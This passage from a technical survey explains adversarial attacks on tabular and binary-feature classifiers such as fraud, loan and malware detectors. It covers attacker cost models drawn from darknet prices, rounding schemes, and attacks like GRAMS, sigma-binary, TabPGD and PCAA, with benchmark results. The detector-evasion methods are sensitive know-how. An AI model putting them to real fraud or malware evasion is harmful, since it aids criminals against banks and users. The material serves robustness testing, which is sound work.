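Some columns can move in only one direction. An existing account gets older but never younger. Norms and Gower's distance are symmetric, so they treat 50 days more and 50 days less as equal. Kireev and colleagues instead use separate prices per unit for decreases and increases:

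c₋ · max(x − x′, 0) + c₊ · max(x′ − x, 0)

If a decrease is impossible, the tester should remove the lower values from the set of valid candidates S(x). A very high penalty would not be enough, because a large budget could still allow the decrease.

### Where the prices come from

Kireev and colleagues set the cost of each change using a mixture of market prices and guesses. For card payments, switching to a different type of card costs about $20, based on darknet markets in the United States. They set a new email domain at $0.20, twice the price of changing the device, because registering an address takes more time. For home loans, a new phone number costs $10, the price of a SIM card on darknet markets, and temporarily transferring a car to another owner costs $100. They include the $1,000 price of a fake university diploma only as an illustration.

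Their price for a better credit score comes from a model of "piggybacking", in which someone with a good score shares a credit account for a fee. They assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Raising the score from x to x′ then costs

$10,000 · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully realistic, since they don't know how the agencies calculate their scores.

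A defender can use rough estimates of what each change costs an attacker, as long as they are no higher than the real prices. A model that withstands every attack within the budget at the estimated prices also withstands every attack within that budget at the real prices. If the estimates are too high, the test will miss attacks that a real attacker could afford.

### Small distance or attacker's cost

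Kireev and colleagues argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited by their cost rather than by similarity to the original input. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 makes an obvious change but profits if the detector accepts it. Imperceptibility also has no clear meaning for a switch from Android to iPhone, but the switch does cost money. Once each change has a price, one can search for the cheapest successful attack and compare its cost with the attacker's gain.

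Simonetto and colleagues cite research with a major bank to argue that staff can stop attacks through manual checks, so an attack on such a system should keep distances small to look inconspicuous. Distances are also easier than prices to apply to a new dataset. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that prices set by hand don't carry over from one domain to another, and they use their numeric limit and feature count to stand in for the attacker's effort.

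However, these distances may not match what people notice. Simonetto and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the proposed measures against human judgement, and they chose L2 because it was the most established. A bank clerk usually sees only the altered application, so he can tell whether it looks odd but not how far it has moved from the original. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (2022) comes closer to measuring this oddness with its Mixed Mahalanobis Distance, which is how far a record lies from the distribution of clean data.

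A cost limit has a different weakness, because Kireev and colleagues don't require the altered record to keep its true class. This is harmless in card fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone is used. But an applicant who actually earns $7,000 more may deserve the loan, in which case the classifier's new decision is correct.

Cost is the better limit when software decides alone and the attacker's prices are known at least roughly. When staff also review the records, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught. If nobody can estimate that risk, a tester can count an attack as successful only if the attacker can afford it and the altered record looks ordinary next to real ones. Without any prices, the most defensible choice is a numeric limit for each column plus a cap on how many features can change, because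 it allows category swaps without allowing unlimited changes to the numeric columns.

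## Relaxing bits and integers, then rounding

Budgets that count features or add up prices apply to complete swaps, but a gradient step changes every coordinate slightly. Relaxation avoids this mismatch by letting each bit take any value between 0 and 1 and each integer column take fractional values. The attacker searches this larger set with gradients, then rounds the result to a valid record.

Most of the methods come from malware detection, where a record often consists of thousands of yes/no bits, such as whether a program uses a certain function. These bits don't form groups, so the methods need changes to handle one-hot columns.

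### The rounding gap

The rounding gap is the difference between the model's output for the relaxed solution and its output for the rounded record. In the four-feature example, suppose an attack moves 0.3 from A to B in every feature. Each group becomes 0.7, 0.3, 0 and contributes 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score instead of 0.5. The score is then 4 × 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the relaxed attack succeeds. Rounding each group to its largest value restores A in every feature and returns the score to 0.9, so the attack fails, although swapping A for B in a single feature would have succeeded with a score of −0.1.

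Attacks that minimise the L2 distance tend to produce such solutions. Moving each of the four features by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.85, compared with 1.41 for one complete swap. The shortest relaxed attack moves each feature by just over 0.225, for a distance of 0.64, and rounding undoes all four changes.

Other ways of rounding can break the encoding. Suppose a one-hot group ends up at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the attacker sets every value above 0.5 to 1 and the others to 0, the feature has no category. With a threshold of 0.3, it has two. Picking the largest value always leaves exactly one category, but it ignores how close the second-largest value was.

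Random rounding sets each bit to 1 with probability equal to its value. For this group, only 45% of draws have exactly one active bit. With 20 such groups, about one draw in nine million would be valid. Drawing one category per group, with the three values as probabilities, avoids this problem.

The relaxed set contains every valid record, so the best relaxed attack is always at least as strong as the best valid one. If no relaxed point within the budget fools the model, no valid record within the budget does either. Gradient search can't prove that a neural network has no such relaxed point, because the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

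### Rounding the result of many small steps

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced four attacks on binary records, two of which use relaxation. Each record represents a Windows program as 22,761 bits, one for each system function the program may call. The attacker may switch bits on but not off, since removing a function could break the malware.

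Both relaxed attacks copy the record x to a vector z and take k steps of projected gradient descent, each of size ε, keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1. They then round each coordinate:

x′ⱼ = 1 if zⱼ > α or xⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise

In deterministic rounding (dFGSM), the threshold α is the same for all bits, for example 0.5. In randomised rounding (rFGSM), each bit gets its own random threshold between 0 and 1, so a bit with the value 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1. Finally, the attack compares the rounded record with the original and keeps the one with the higher loss.

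Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, which add up to 1, so a bit that the gradient always pushes upward moves from 0 to 1. After 20 steps it would have reached 0.4, and deterministic rounding at 0.5 would have returned it to 0. An attack with too few or too small steps can therefore fail even against a weak model.

The condition "or xⱼ = 1" restores any original bit that the search has lowered. This creates a second kind of gap, because the relaxed solution may succeed partly by removing functions that the final record still contains.

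### Bit Gradient Ascent and Bit Coordinate Ascent

The other two attacks never leave the set of binary records. At each step they compute the gradient at the current record and estimate how much the loss would rise if they flipped bit j:

gⱼ = (1 − 2xⱼ) · ∂L/∂xⱼ

The factor 1 − 2xⱼ is +1 when bit j is off and −1 when it is on, so gⱼ is positive whenever flipping the bit should help the attacker.

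Bit Gradient Ascent (BGA) flips every bit for which

gⱼ ≥ ‖∇L‖₂ / √m

where m is the number of bits. The right-hand side is the root mean square of the partial derivatives, so BGA flips the bits whose estimated effect is at least typical in size. Bit Coordinate Ascent (BCA) flips only the bit with the largest gⱼ. After each step, both attacks switch all the original bits back on. After k steps, they return the visited record with the highest loss, so an unsuccessful late step does no harm.

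BCA's rule, as published, can get stuck. If the largest gⱼ belongs to an original bit, BCA switches that bit off and the restoring step switches it on again. The record is then unchanged, so BCA picks the same bit in every remaining step. A tester can prevent this by choosing only among bits that are allowed to change.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested the attacks on an ordinary neural network and on networks that had also learned from attacked records, a method called adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of 3,800 malicious test records that each network classified as benign.

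| Network | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
| Trained on dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| Trained on rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained on BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Trained on BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 |

BCA could switch on at most 50 bits in its 50 steps, which probably explains much of its poor result on the ordinary network. If the code followed the published rule, BCA may also have wasted some of those steps on original bits.

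The network trained on rFGSM looks robust to all four attacks, but another, earlier attack that adds one feature at a time evaded it with 35% of the records. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, later found much larger weaknesses in networks of this kind. They argue that the loss of a relaxed solution can be a poor guide to the loss of the rounded record, and that flipping one bit at a time is too slow with 22,761 bits.

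Their attack, GRAMS, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current binary record.
2. Flip the b permitted bits with the largest absolute derivatives in the direction the gradient indicates, starting with b = 8.
3. If the loss rises, keep the new record and double b. Otherwise, return to the old record and halve b.
4. Stop when flipping even one bit doesn't help.

GRAMS has no rounding gap, because it computes the loss of an actual binary record before accepting a change. It can still get stuck. When it does, a second version multiplies the gradient by random numbers and flips between 1 and 20 bits at a time. After ten attempts in a row without progress, it runs the basic search once more.

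Training a network on rFGSM protected it mostly against rFGSM, which succeeded with 8.0% of the records, barely more than the 7.2% that the network missed without any attack. Basic GRAMS succeeded with 42.4%, and the version with random jumps with 63.6%. In a competition on the same kind of data, GRAMS had no access to the target models but still evaded an rFGSM-trained network with 44.3% of its records, whereas rFGSM with full access achieved 5.8%.

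### Moving a whole one-hot group

None of these bit rules is safe for one-hot columns. In the four-feature example, let the loss be the negative of the score. Its derivative is −0.5 for each A, +0.5 for each B and 0 for each C. Flipping any A or B bit has an estimated gain of 0.5, while BGA's threshold is √(2/12) ≈ 0.41, so BGA switches every A off and every B on. If it then switches the original bits back on, as in the malware tests, each feature has both A and B, and the score is −1.1 for a record that can't exist. Without that step, the result happens to be valid, but it changes four features where one would have been enough.

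BCA doesn't produce a valid record in its first step either, because it flips only one bit.

To fix this, the attacker has to rate complete swaps. The estimated gain from replacing the current category with a new one is

gain = ∂L/∂x(new) − ∂L/∂x(current)

In the example, swapping from A to B gains 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, and swapping from A to C gains 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. BCA makes the single best swap, which lowers the score to −0.1. BGA and GRAMS can make several swaps per step, but only one per feature. In a neural network these gains are only estimates, so the attacker has to check the loss after each swap.

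The restoring step must also be removed, because it would bring back the old category alongside the new one. The list of permitted swaps should specify which features an attacker may alter.

### Prioritized Binary Rounding

A method from 2025, Prioritized Binary Rounding, uses the relaxed solution to decide which bits to change first. It starts again from the original record and works through these steps:

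1. Measure how far each coordinate has moved in the relaxed solution.
2. Discard movements below a threshold τ and sort the rest from largest to smallest.
3. Take the next bit on the list and set it to 1 if the relaxed attack raised it, or to 0 if the attack lowered it.
4. Run the classifier. If the record now gets the desired label, stop. Otherwise return to step 3.

A bit that moved from 0 to 0.3 can become 1, even though 0.3 is below 0.5. Stopping early keeps the number of changes small. The method's developers say the order reflects both the size of a change and the feature's importance to the model, but the published procedure sorts by size alone. A large movement with little effect can therefore come first and add an unnecessary change.

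They tested the method on Android apps from the MalScan dataset, each described by 10,000 bits, and attacked 3,104 malicious ones. They rounded the relaxed outputs of two attacks in three ways: with the new method, with a fixed threshold and at random. For Carlini–Wagner outputs, the new method beat the other two but still did clearly worse than the relaxed attack. With no limit on the number of changes, it succeeded in 100% of cases against an undefended network. The other attack, σ-zero, tries to change as few coordinates as possible, and its rounded results on the undefended network were almost as good as the relaxed ones. Random rounding did worst with σ-zero.

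Prioritized Binary Rounding has one advantage in this comparison because it can try one record for every bit that moved, while a fixed threshold produces only one record to try. The method is therefore partly a short search guided by the relaxed solution. This is useful to a tester who can easily run the model many times, but an attacker with a limited number of queries has to count the extra runs.

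For one-hot columns, the list should contain features instead of bits. In the four-feature example, the relaxed solution moves eight bits by 0.3 each. If the method happens to switch off two A bits first, the score falls to −0.1 and the search stops at a record with two empty groups. If it instead sorts the features by how much the strongest new category has gained and replaces one whole category at a time, its first change is a swap from A to B, which succeeds. The method then finds the attack that rounding to the largest value missed, using the same relaxed solution.

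### When the rounding scheme matters

The advantage of Prioritized Binary Rounding seems to contradict *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019), which concluded that the rounding scheme matters little. The paper compared dFGSM with rFGSM on two sets of Android apps. Both attacks evaded the detector with 15% of the malicious apps in one set and 100% in the other, which had only 398 apps in total.

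Both attacks take the same gradient steps and differ only in whether the final rounding thresholds are fixed or random. If the steps have already moved every coordinate to 0 or 1, both attacks produce the same record. This probably happened in the 2019 tests, where both also changed 7.16 features on average. Carlini–Wagner stops at a small L2 distance and leaves many coordinates fractional, so its result depends more on the rounding.

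The results of Al-Dujaili and colleagues support a narrower version of the 2019 finding. On the ordinary network, deterministic and randomised rounding both reached 99.7%. On the network trained on BGA, deterministic rounding reached 39.6% and randomised rounding 17.8%. On the network trained on dFGSM, randomised rounding reached 21.1% and deterministic rounding 6.4%. Equal results on an undefended model therefore don't mean that a tester can use the two schemes interchangeably on a hardened one.

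Podschwadt and Takabi also found larger differences between search methods than between rounding schemes. On the set where both rounded attacks reached 15%, an attack that switched on one promising feature at a time reached 32.8%. BGA did no better than unmodified malware on either set, although it had reached 99.7% in the 2018 tests. They do not explain this difference, and a tester should not rely on a single bit-ascent method.

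### The sigma-binary attack

The developers of Prioritized Binary Rounding also built an attack around it. Their sigma-binary attack tries to avoid small fractional changes from the start. It adds a penalty to the loss that approximates the number of changed bits, known as the Hamming distance:

H(δ) = Σ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ)

Here δⱼ is the change in coordinate j, and σ is a small positive number. An unchanged coordinate adds 0 and a complete flip adds almost 1. Unlike an exact count, H changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. With σ = 0.01, it ranks the two solutions of the four-feature example in the opposite order from the L2 norm:

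| Change | Squared L2 distance | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 moved from A to B in all four features | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| One complete swap | 2 | 1.98 |

The penalty also pulls a coordinate back towards its original value about 30 times as strongly after a move of 0.3 as after a move of 1. It therefore tends to remove small changes and leave complete flips in place.

The attack then repeatedly takes a gradient step, keeps all values between 0 and 1, sets the smallest changes to zero and rounds a copy of the result with Prioritized Binary Rounding. The cut-off for small changes rises when the relaxed record is misclassified and falls when it isn't. If the rounded copy is also misclassified and has fewer changes than the best one so far, the attack stores it. The search continues from the fractional values, so an unsuccessful rounding doesn't undo its progress.

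The attack also adjusts the confidence, which is the margin by which the relaxed record must cross the decision boundary. A relaxed record that barely crosses the boundary can easily end up back on the original side when rounded, but one far beyond it may contain more changes than necessary. The attack starts with a small margin. Once the loss stops improving, it varies the margin within a fixed range, including negative values, to explore other relaxed records near the boundary, some of which may round to a successful record with fewer changes.

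### Testing PAD-SMA again

The PAD-SMA defence combines a malware classifier with a second network that flags suspicious records. Both are trained adversarially with a mixture of attacks. Its developers reported that it detected more than 83.45% of the malware under each of 27 attacks, so each attack's success rate was below 16.55%. The sigma-binary attack had a success rate of 94.56% against it.

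The table shows the percentage of malicious records for which the attack succeeded, by how many of the 10,000 bits it was allowed to change. The last column gives the median number of changes in successful attacks.

| Defence | Up to 10 bits | Up to 50 bits | No limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Trained on rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
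| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

PAD-SMA was the strongest of these defences only when there was no limit on the number of changes. AT-MaxMA held up better when attacks were limited to 50 changes or fewer. PAD-SMA also flagged 10.43% of benign apps as malware, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network.

Sigma-binary accounts for only part of the jump from 16.55% to 94.56%. In the same 2025 tests, ordinary PGD with an L2 norm reached 79.90% against PAD-SMA after Prioritized Binary Rounding, and σ-zero reached 79.64%. Sigma-binary therefore added about 15 percentage points over the older attacks in this set-up. The rest of the jump must come from other differences between the tests, such as the rounding, the 10,000 gradient steps per record or the lack of a limit on changes. The published rounding procedure can also switch bits off, which gives the attacker more options than the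 add-only rule of Al-Dujaili and colleagues.

Carlini–Wagner had a success rate of only 36.82% against PAD-SMA, even with the improved rounding. Its relaxed solutions lie close to the decision boundary, so small changes can undo them, whereas PGD pushes further past the boundary. An attack that seems best because it makes the smallest changes before rounding may therefore be a poor choice when the result must be rounded.

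The success rate also depended on whether the attack took the second network into account. When sigma-binary targeted only the malware classifier, it always fooled that classifier, but the second network flagged 96.68% of the altered records, which left a success rate of 3.32%. A tester who used that version would have concluded that PAD-SMA was almost unbreakable.

### Integer columns

For an integer column, the timing of the rounding matters as well as the method. Suppose a record has two failed logins and every gradient step adds 0.3. If the attack rounds to the nearest whole number after each step, 2 becomes 2.3 and then 2 again, so the value stays at 2 however many steps the attack takes.

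This stall occurs whenever a step is smaller than 0.5 in the column's own units. In a column scaled from a range of 0 to 10 logins, a step of 0.02 is 0.2 logins, so rounding always cancels it. In a column that ranges up to 3 billion bytes, the same step is 60 million bytes, and rounding makes no practical difference. The attack then changes only the wide columns, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is insensitive to the narrow ones.

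Always rounding up removes the stall but biases the search. The table follows four steps of +0.3 under three methods:

| Step | Nearest, after each step | Up, after each step | Continuous copy | Copy rounded for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 3 |

Rounding up after every step turns four steps of 0.3 into an increase of 4. If the gradient points downward, a login count of 3 becomes 2.7, which rounds back up to 3. The count can never fall, so an attack that needs fewer logins will fail.

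To stop rounding from erasing small steps, the attack keeps a continuous copy of the input. It adds every step to this copy and tests a rounded version, but never writes the rounded values back. Small steps then accumulate until they raise or lower the login count by one. Sigma-binary treats its bits in much the same way.

CAPGD, a gradient attack for tabular data by Simonetto and colleagues, uses a repair operator to return the record to the valid space after every step. It also halves its step size when progress slows. If such a repair rounds integer columns, a column that moved at first may stall later, when the steps are too small to change the rounded value, so a tester should check how the code handles fractional values.

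Rounding at the end can still weaken an attack. *DMS* (2024) studies this problem in images, where attacks lose strength when software stores fractional pixel values as whole numbers. One of its two methods rounds each pixel in the direction of the gradient, so that the rounding also pushes towards a wrong prediction. In tests on two large datasets, both methods preserved more of the attack's strength than rounding to the nearest whole number, always rounding down or always rounding up. In a table, the same idea would turn 2.3 logins into 3 if more logins help the attacker. This step may be too large for a column with a narrow range, so the tester has to check the budget again after rounding.

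*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), which also describes CAPGD, does the opposite when it checks the finished record. It rounds integers back toward their original values, so 2.9 becomes 2 if the original value was 2. The rounded value can't exceed a limit that the fractional value was within, but the attack loses any change smaller than 1. A tester can avoid this loss by making the limits whole numbers before the search. If a record has 25 packets and may gain at most 10%, the limit is 27.5. If the tester lowers it to 27, rounding to the nearest integer can't exceed it.

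A continuous copy also helps one-hot groups get past the halfway point, but it doesn't determine which groups to change. If the attack in the four-feature example keeps moving all the features at the same rate, all four groups switch from A to B at once. The score drops from 0.9 to −3.1, but the record has four changes, so the attack fails under a budget of one feature. The group version of Prioritized Binary Rounding applies the four swaps to the original record one at a time and succeeds after the first. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead adapted the gradient search itself to tables in an attack called TabPGD.

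## Gradient search that keeps one category per feature

A one-hot group with three categories has three coordinates. If none is negative and they sum to 1, the group is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three categories. Every other point is a mixture, such as (0.7, 0.3, 0). For any number of categories, this set is called a simplex. An attack that stays inside it can't set every category in a group to 0 or set two to 1, but it still needs a way to reach a corner, because only the corners are valid.

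PGD without this constraint ends up far from the corners. In their 2025 benchmark, He and colleagues found that PGD was the only attack that consistently changed categorical features, and that it changed about half of them. On Adult, they count 99 categorical coordinates, which encode eight features. Switching the category of all eight features changes at most 16 coordinates, so if PGD changed about 50, most of those changes can't belong to a valid record.

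### Projection, softmax and the straight-through estimator

One way to respect the constraint is to take an ordinary gradient step and then move each group to the nearest point of the simplex. This projection subtracts the same amount θ from every coordinate and sets negative results to 0:

pⱼ = max(vⱼ − θ, 0), with θ chosen so that all pⱼ add up to 1

A gradient step of 0.1 turned the group for ftp into 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.1. Projecting it with θ = 0.033 gives roughly 0.07, 0.87, 0.07, 0, which removes the negative value but leaves three services partly active. The projection reaches a corner only if one coordinate exceeds all the others by at least 1.

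Cat-PGD, which Kireev and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps each feature on its simplex and the total cost of changes within a budget. Each category has a price, and a partial move costs a proportional share, so moving 0.3 towards a $10 category costs $3. After each gradient step, the attack alternates between projecting onto the simplexes and onto the set of affordable changes, with corrections that lead it to the nearest point satisfying both constraints.

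This relaxation is as tight as a convex one can be, but its solutions can still be fractional. Suppose each swap in the four-feature example costs 1 and the budget is 1. All four features have the same gradient, so Cat-PGD moves 0.25 from A to B in each. Every group becomes 0.75, 0.25, 0, and the score is 4 × 0.25 − 1.1 = −0.1. One complete swap gives the same score for the same cost, so the search does not favour the valid solution over the mixture. Picking the largest value in each group restores A everywhere. Kireev and colleagues used Cat-PGD to generate training examples and measured robustness with a search over complete records, although that search took 1 to 10 seconds per example.

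A softmax makes the projection unnecessary. The attack stores a free number aⱼ for each category and computes the coordinates from these numbers:

pⱼ = exp(aⱼ / τ) / (exp(a₁ / τ) + … + exp(a_d / τ))

The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. Lowering the temperature τ moves them closer to a single category. For the inputs 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a temperature of 0.25 gives 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. No finite inputs give exactly 1, 0 and 0, so a final rounding step is needed to get a one-hot vector.

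It is also slow near the corners. The derivative of pⱼ with respect to aⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/τ. At τ = 1 this is 0.25 for a coordinate of 0.5, but only about 0.01 for a coordinate of 0.01. An attack that starts very close to the original category therefore takes very small steps at first.

An extra term in the loss can push a mixture towards a corner. DNA, a 2023 attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues list among 19 gradient-based attacks on tables, includes the entropy of the relaxed categories in its loss. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is 0 at a corner and 0.61 for a group with values 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Penalising it therefore favours putting all the weight on one category.

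The straight-through estimator keeps a continuous copy of each one-hot group, but the model receives a rounded version with a single 1, for the category with the largest value in the copy. The attack computes the gradient at this rounded record and adds it to the copy as if no rounding had taken place, so the gradient is only an estimate. Every record the model classifies still has one category per feature, so the search can stop at any of them.

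An attack can keep every encoding valid and still change more features than necessary. In the four-feature example, the continuous copy again switches all four features to B at once, although one swap would be enough.

### TabPGD

TabPGD also gives the model complete categories, and it adapts the rest of PGD to columns with different ranges. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Start from a random record within the numeric limit.
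2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every coordinate.
3. Move each numeric column j by α · Rⱼ in the direction that increases the loss, where Rⱼ is the column's range.
4. Round the integer columns.
5. In every categorical feature, add the new gradient to a running sum for each category, and select the category with the largest sum.
6. Bring the numbers back into their allowed ranges and to within ε · Rⱼ of their original values.
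7. Stop if the model gets the record wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

The tests used ε = 1/30, α = ε/100 and 100 iterations. In an income column that runs from $0 to $10,000, each step therefore changes the value by $3.33.

The running sums smooth out changes in the gradient's direction. Suppose the gradient first favours B over A by 1.0 and then, after the feature switches to B, favours A over B by 0.4. B's sum is still 0.6 higher, so the feature doesn't switch back. These sums start at zero, unlike the continuous copy in the straight-through estimator, which starts with a 1 for the current category. The original category therefore has no initial advantage, and a feature can switch after a single gradient, however weak.

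In the four-feature example, the sums after one gradient are −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and 0 for C in every feature. TabPGD switches all four to B and succeeds with a score of −3.1. The limit ε doesn't prevent this because it applies only to ordered columns.

A variant called CWL0 reduces the number of changes. It runs TabPGD, rates the importance of every feature and freezes the least important one at its original value. Then it runs TabPGD again on the remaining features. It repeats this for up to 30 rounds, or until the attack no longer makes progress. The importance of a numeric column is

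gᵢ · δᵢ / Rᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at the altered record and δᵢ is the change. For a categorical feature, the method adds up this product over the whole one-hot group. A swap from A to B has changes of −1 and +1 and gradients of −0.5 and +0.5, so its importance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, exactly the effect of the swap on the score. All four features tie. After CWL0 has frozen any three of them, one swap is left, and the score is −0.1. In a neural network the importance is only an estimate, and because CWL0 never unfreezes a feature, an early mistake can rule out the smallest attack.

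According to the text, TabPGD rounds integers to the nearest whole number, but the pseudocode rounds them up, so the code needs to be checked. With the settings above, one step is 1/3,000 of a column's range. Rounding to the nearest integer would therefore undo every step in a column with a range below 1,500, while rounding up would prevent values in such a column from decreasing. In one published example, the number of digits in a web address fell from 15 to 14. Rounding up can't produce this decrease, but the random start or a later repair could.

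Clipping after rounding can also bring fractions back. Suppose an applicant has two children, the column runs from 0 to 10, and the value may change by at most one thirtieth of that range. Rounding up gives 3, but the final clipping reduces it to 2.33. Whole-number limits prevent this.

### Valid encodings and mined rules in CaFA

CaFA is the complete system built around TabPGD. If TabPGD's output breaks a rule that CaFA extracted from the training data, a logic solver changes some of the features until the record satisfies all the rules. CaFA tries to let the solver change as few features as possible, and at most half.

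Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the parts of the system on neural networks with five hidden layers. Five of the ten features in the phishing data are categorical, as are four of the 11 in the bank marketing data and seven of the 13 in Adult. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of test records that the model misclassified, and the second is the percentage that it misclassified and that satisfied the rules.

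| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 / 0.3 | 100 / 4.9 | 100 / 3.5 |
| PGD with solver | 95.8 / 2.3 | 30.9 / 14.1 | 65.1 / 8.5 |
| TabPGD | 99.8 / 19.3 | 77.1 / 9.9 | 86.6 / 16.3 |
| TabPGD with solver | 78.5 / 67.0 | 54.5 / 28.4 | 72.6 / 32.5 |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 94.0 / 47.4 | 78.1 / 16.0 | 87.5 / 20.4 |
| TabPGD with CWL0 and solver | 63.5 / 58.5 | 44.7 / 27.3 | 65.2 / 32.4 |

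If a tester requires only valid encodings, the relevant success rates are the first numbers for TabPGD, because the attack keeps every one-hot group intact. PGD's 100% is not comparable because PGD could change each normalised coordinate by up to 100, far beyond any real value, while TabPGD could move a numeric column by only a thirtieth of its range.

The second numbers depend on both the search and the solver. Averaged over the three datasets, PGD alone reaches 2.9%. Adding the solver raises this to 8.3%, while replacing PGD with TabPGD, without the solver, raises it to 15.2%. Making both changes raises it to 42.7%, a much larger gain than the two separate gains combined. This is probably because TabPGD's records are close enough to real ones for the solver to repair them without undoing the attack.

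None of these comparisons isolates the effect of valid encodings, because TabPGD also uses scaled steps and the much tighter numeric limit. To measure that effect, a tester would have to give both attacks the same steps and limits for numeric columns and change only how they handle categories.

The benefit of the mined rules is also hard to judge from the table, because the solver repairs records with the same rules that the researchers use to assess them. The rules are imperfect, too. On the bank data, 11.7% of unaltered test records broke at least one mined rule, and the mined rules flagged only about three quarters of the records that the researchers had altered to break a known rule.

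The search mattered more under a more permissive set of rules, which caught 7.9% of such records. On the phishing data, TabPGD without the solver succeeded within those rules in 54.7% of cases, compared with 3.3% for PGD. Adding the solver raised TabPGD's success rate to 82.5%. On the bank data, the solver lowered PGD's success rate from 54.3% to 26.9% because its repairs often restored the correct prediction.

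The most direct evidence comes from 11 phishing pages that Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild by hand. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector, but the mined rules brought no improvement over TabPGD with CWL0 alone. The sample is small, but the result suggests that correct encodings and few changes accounted for most of the success. On the phishing data in the table, CWL0 also reduced the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 2.1 among the successes that satisfied the rules, and by itself raised the share of such successes from 19.3% to 47.4%.

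In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training examples. They ran the attack on Adult, the bank marketing data and a different phishing dataset. From their image and tabular experiments together, they conclude that kernel machines are more robust. They tested three values of ε from 0.01 to 0.075, but in TabPGD as published, ε limits only the changes to ordered columns. The attack can swap every category even at the smallest value, so the three settings don't test different budgets for the categorical features. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

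### PCAA: a search over category probabilities

TabPGD selects one category per feature at every step. The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA) of Xu and colleagues instead optimizes a probability distribution πᵢ over the categories of each feature i, and draws complete records from these distributions. Each draw picks exactly one category for each feature, independently of the other features, so the encoding is always valid.

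The attack looks for the distribution with the highest expected loss:

maximise E[L(f(x′), y)] for x′ drawn from π, subject to P(more than k features change) ≤ δ

The probability δ is small. Without the constraint, this problem has the same optimum as a search over single records, because no average can exceed the loss of the highest-loss record, and a distribution that always draws that record reaches it. The expected loss is also an average over valid records, whereas an ordinary relaxation evaluates the model at a mixture that is not a valid record.

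The probability in the constraint has no convenient gradient, so PCAA replaces it with a sum of cross-entropies. For one feature, the cross-entropy between the original category and πᵢ is −log πᵢ(xᵢ), the negative logarithm of the probability of keeping that category. The attack then maximises

E[L(f(x′), y)] − λ · max(0, −log π₁(x₁) − … − log πₙ(xₙ) − ζ)

where ζ is the allowance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the draws are independent, the sum of the logarithms is the negative logarithm of the probability that nothing changes. Keeping it below ζ means that a draw leaves the record unaltered with a probability of at least e^(−ζ). It also keeps the expected number of changes below ζ, since −log p is never smaller than 1 − p. It doesn't limit the changes in an individual draw, so the attack has to count them afterwards.

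Suppose every feature in the four-feature example has a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Choosing the likeliest category restores A everywhere, as rounding did with the same numbers. A random draw contains at least one swap, and therefore succeeds, with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If the budget allows only one change, the draw must contain exactly one swap, which has probability

4 · 0.3 · 0.7³ ≈ 0.41

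Ten random draws then have a more than 99% chance of finding a successful attack that rounding to the largest value would miss.

However, the penalty is only a rough substitute for a limit on the number of changes. The distribution above has a cross-entropy of 4 · (−log 0.7) ≈ 1.43. With the same penalty, PCAA could leave three features alone and give B a probability of 0.76 in the fourth. A draw from this distribution never changes more than one feature, and it succeeds 76% of the time instead of 41%. But its expected score is 0.14, compared with −0.3 for the even spread. If the loss is the negative of the score, the optimisation selects the even spread, which is worse for an attacker with a budget of one change. A swap with probability 1 would have an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

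In practice the distributions may be less spread out. Xu and colleagues plotted them for randomly chosen features of the intrusion data, and in each plot one category had a much higher probability than the rest. This was the original category for some features and a new one for others.

### Gradients through random draws

A random draw jumps from one category to another, so it has no useful derivative with respect to the probabilities. PCAA uses a method called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise gⱼ to the logarithm of each probability and applies a softmax:

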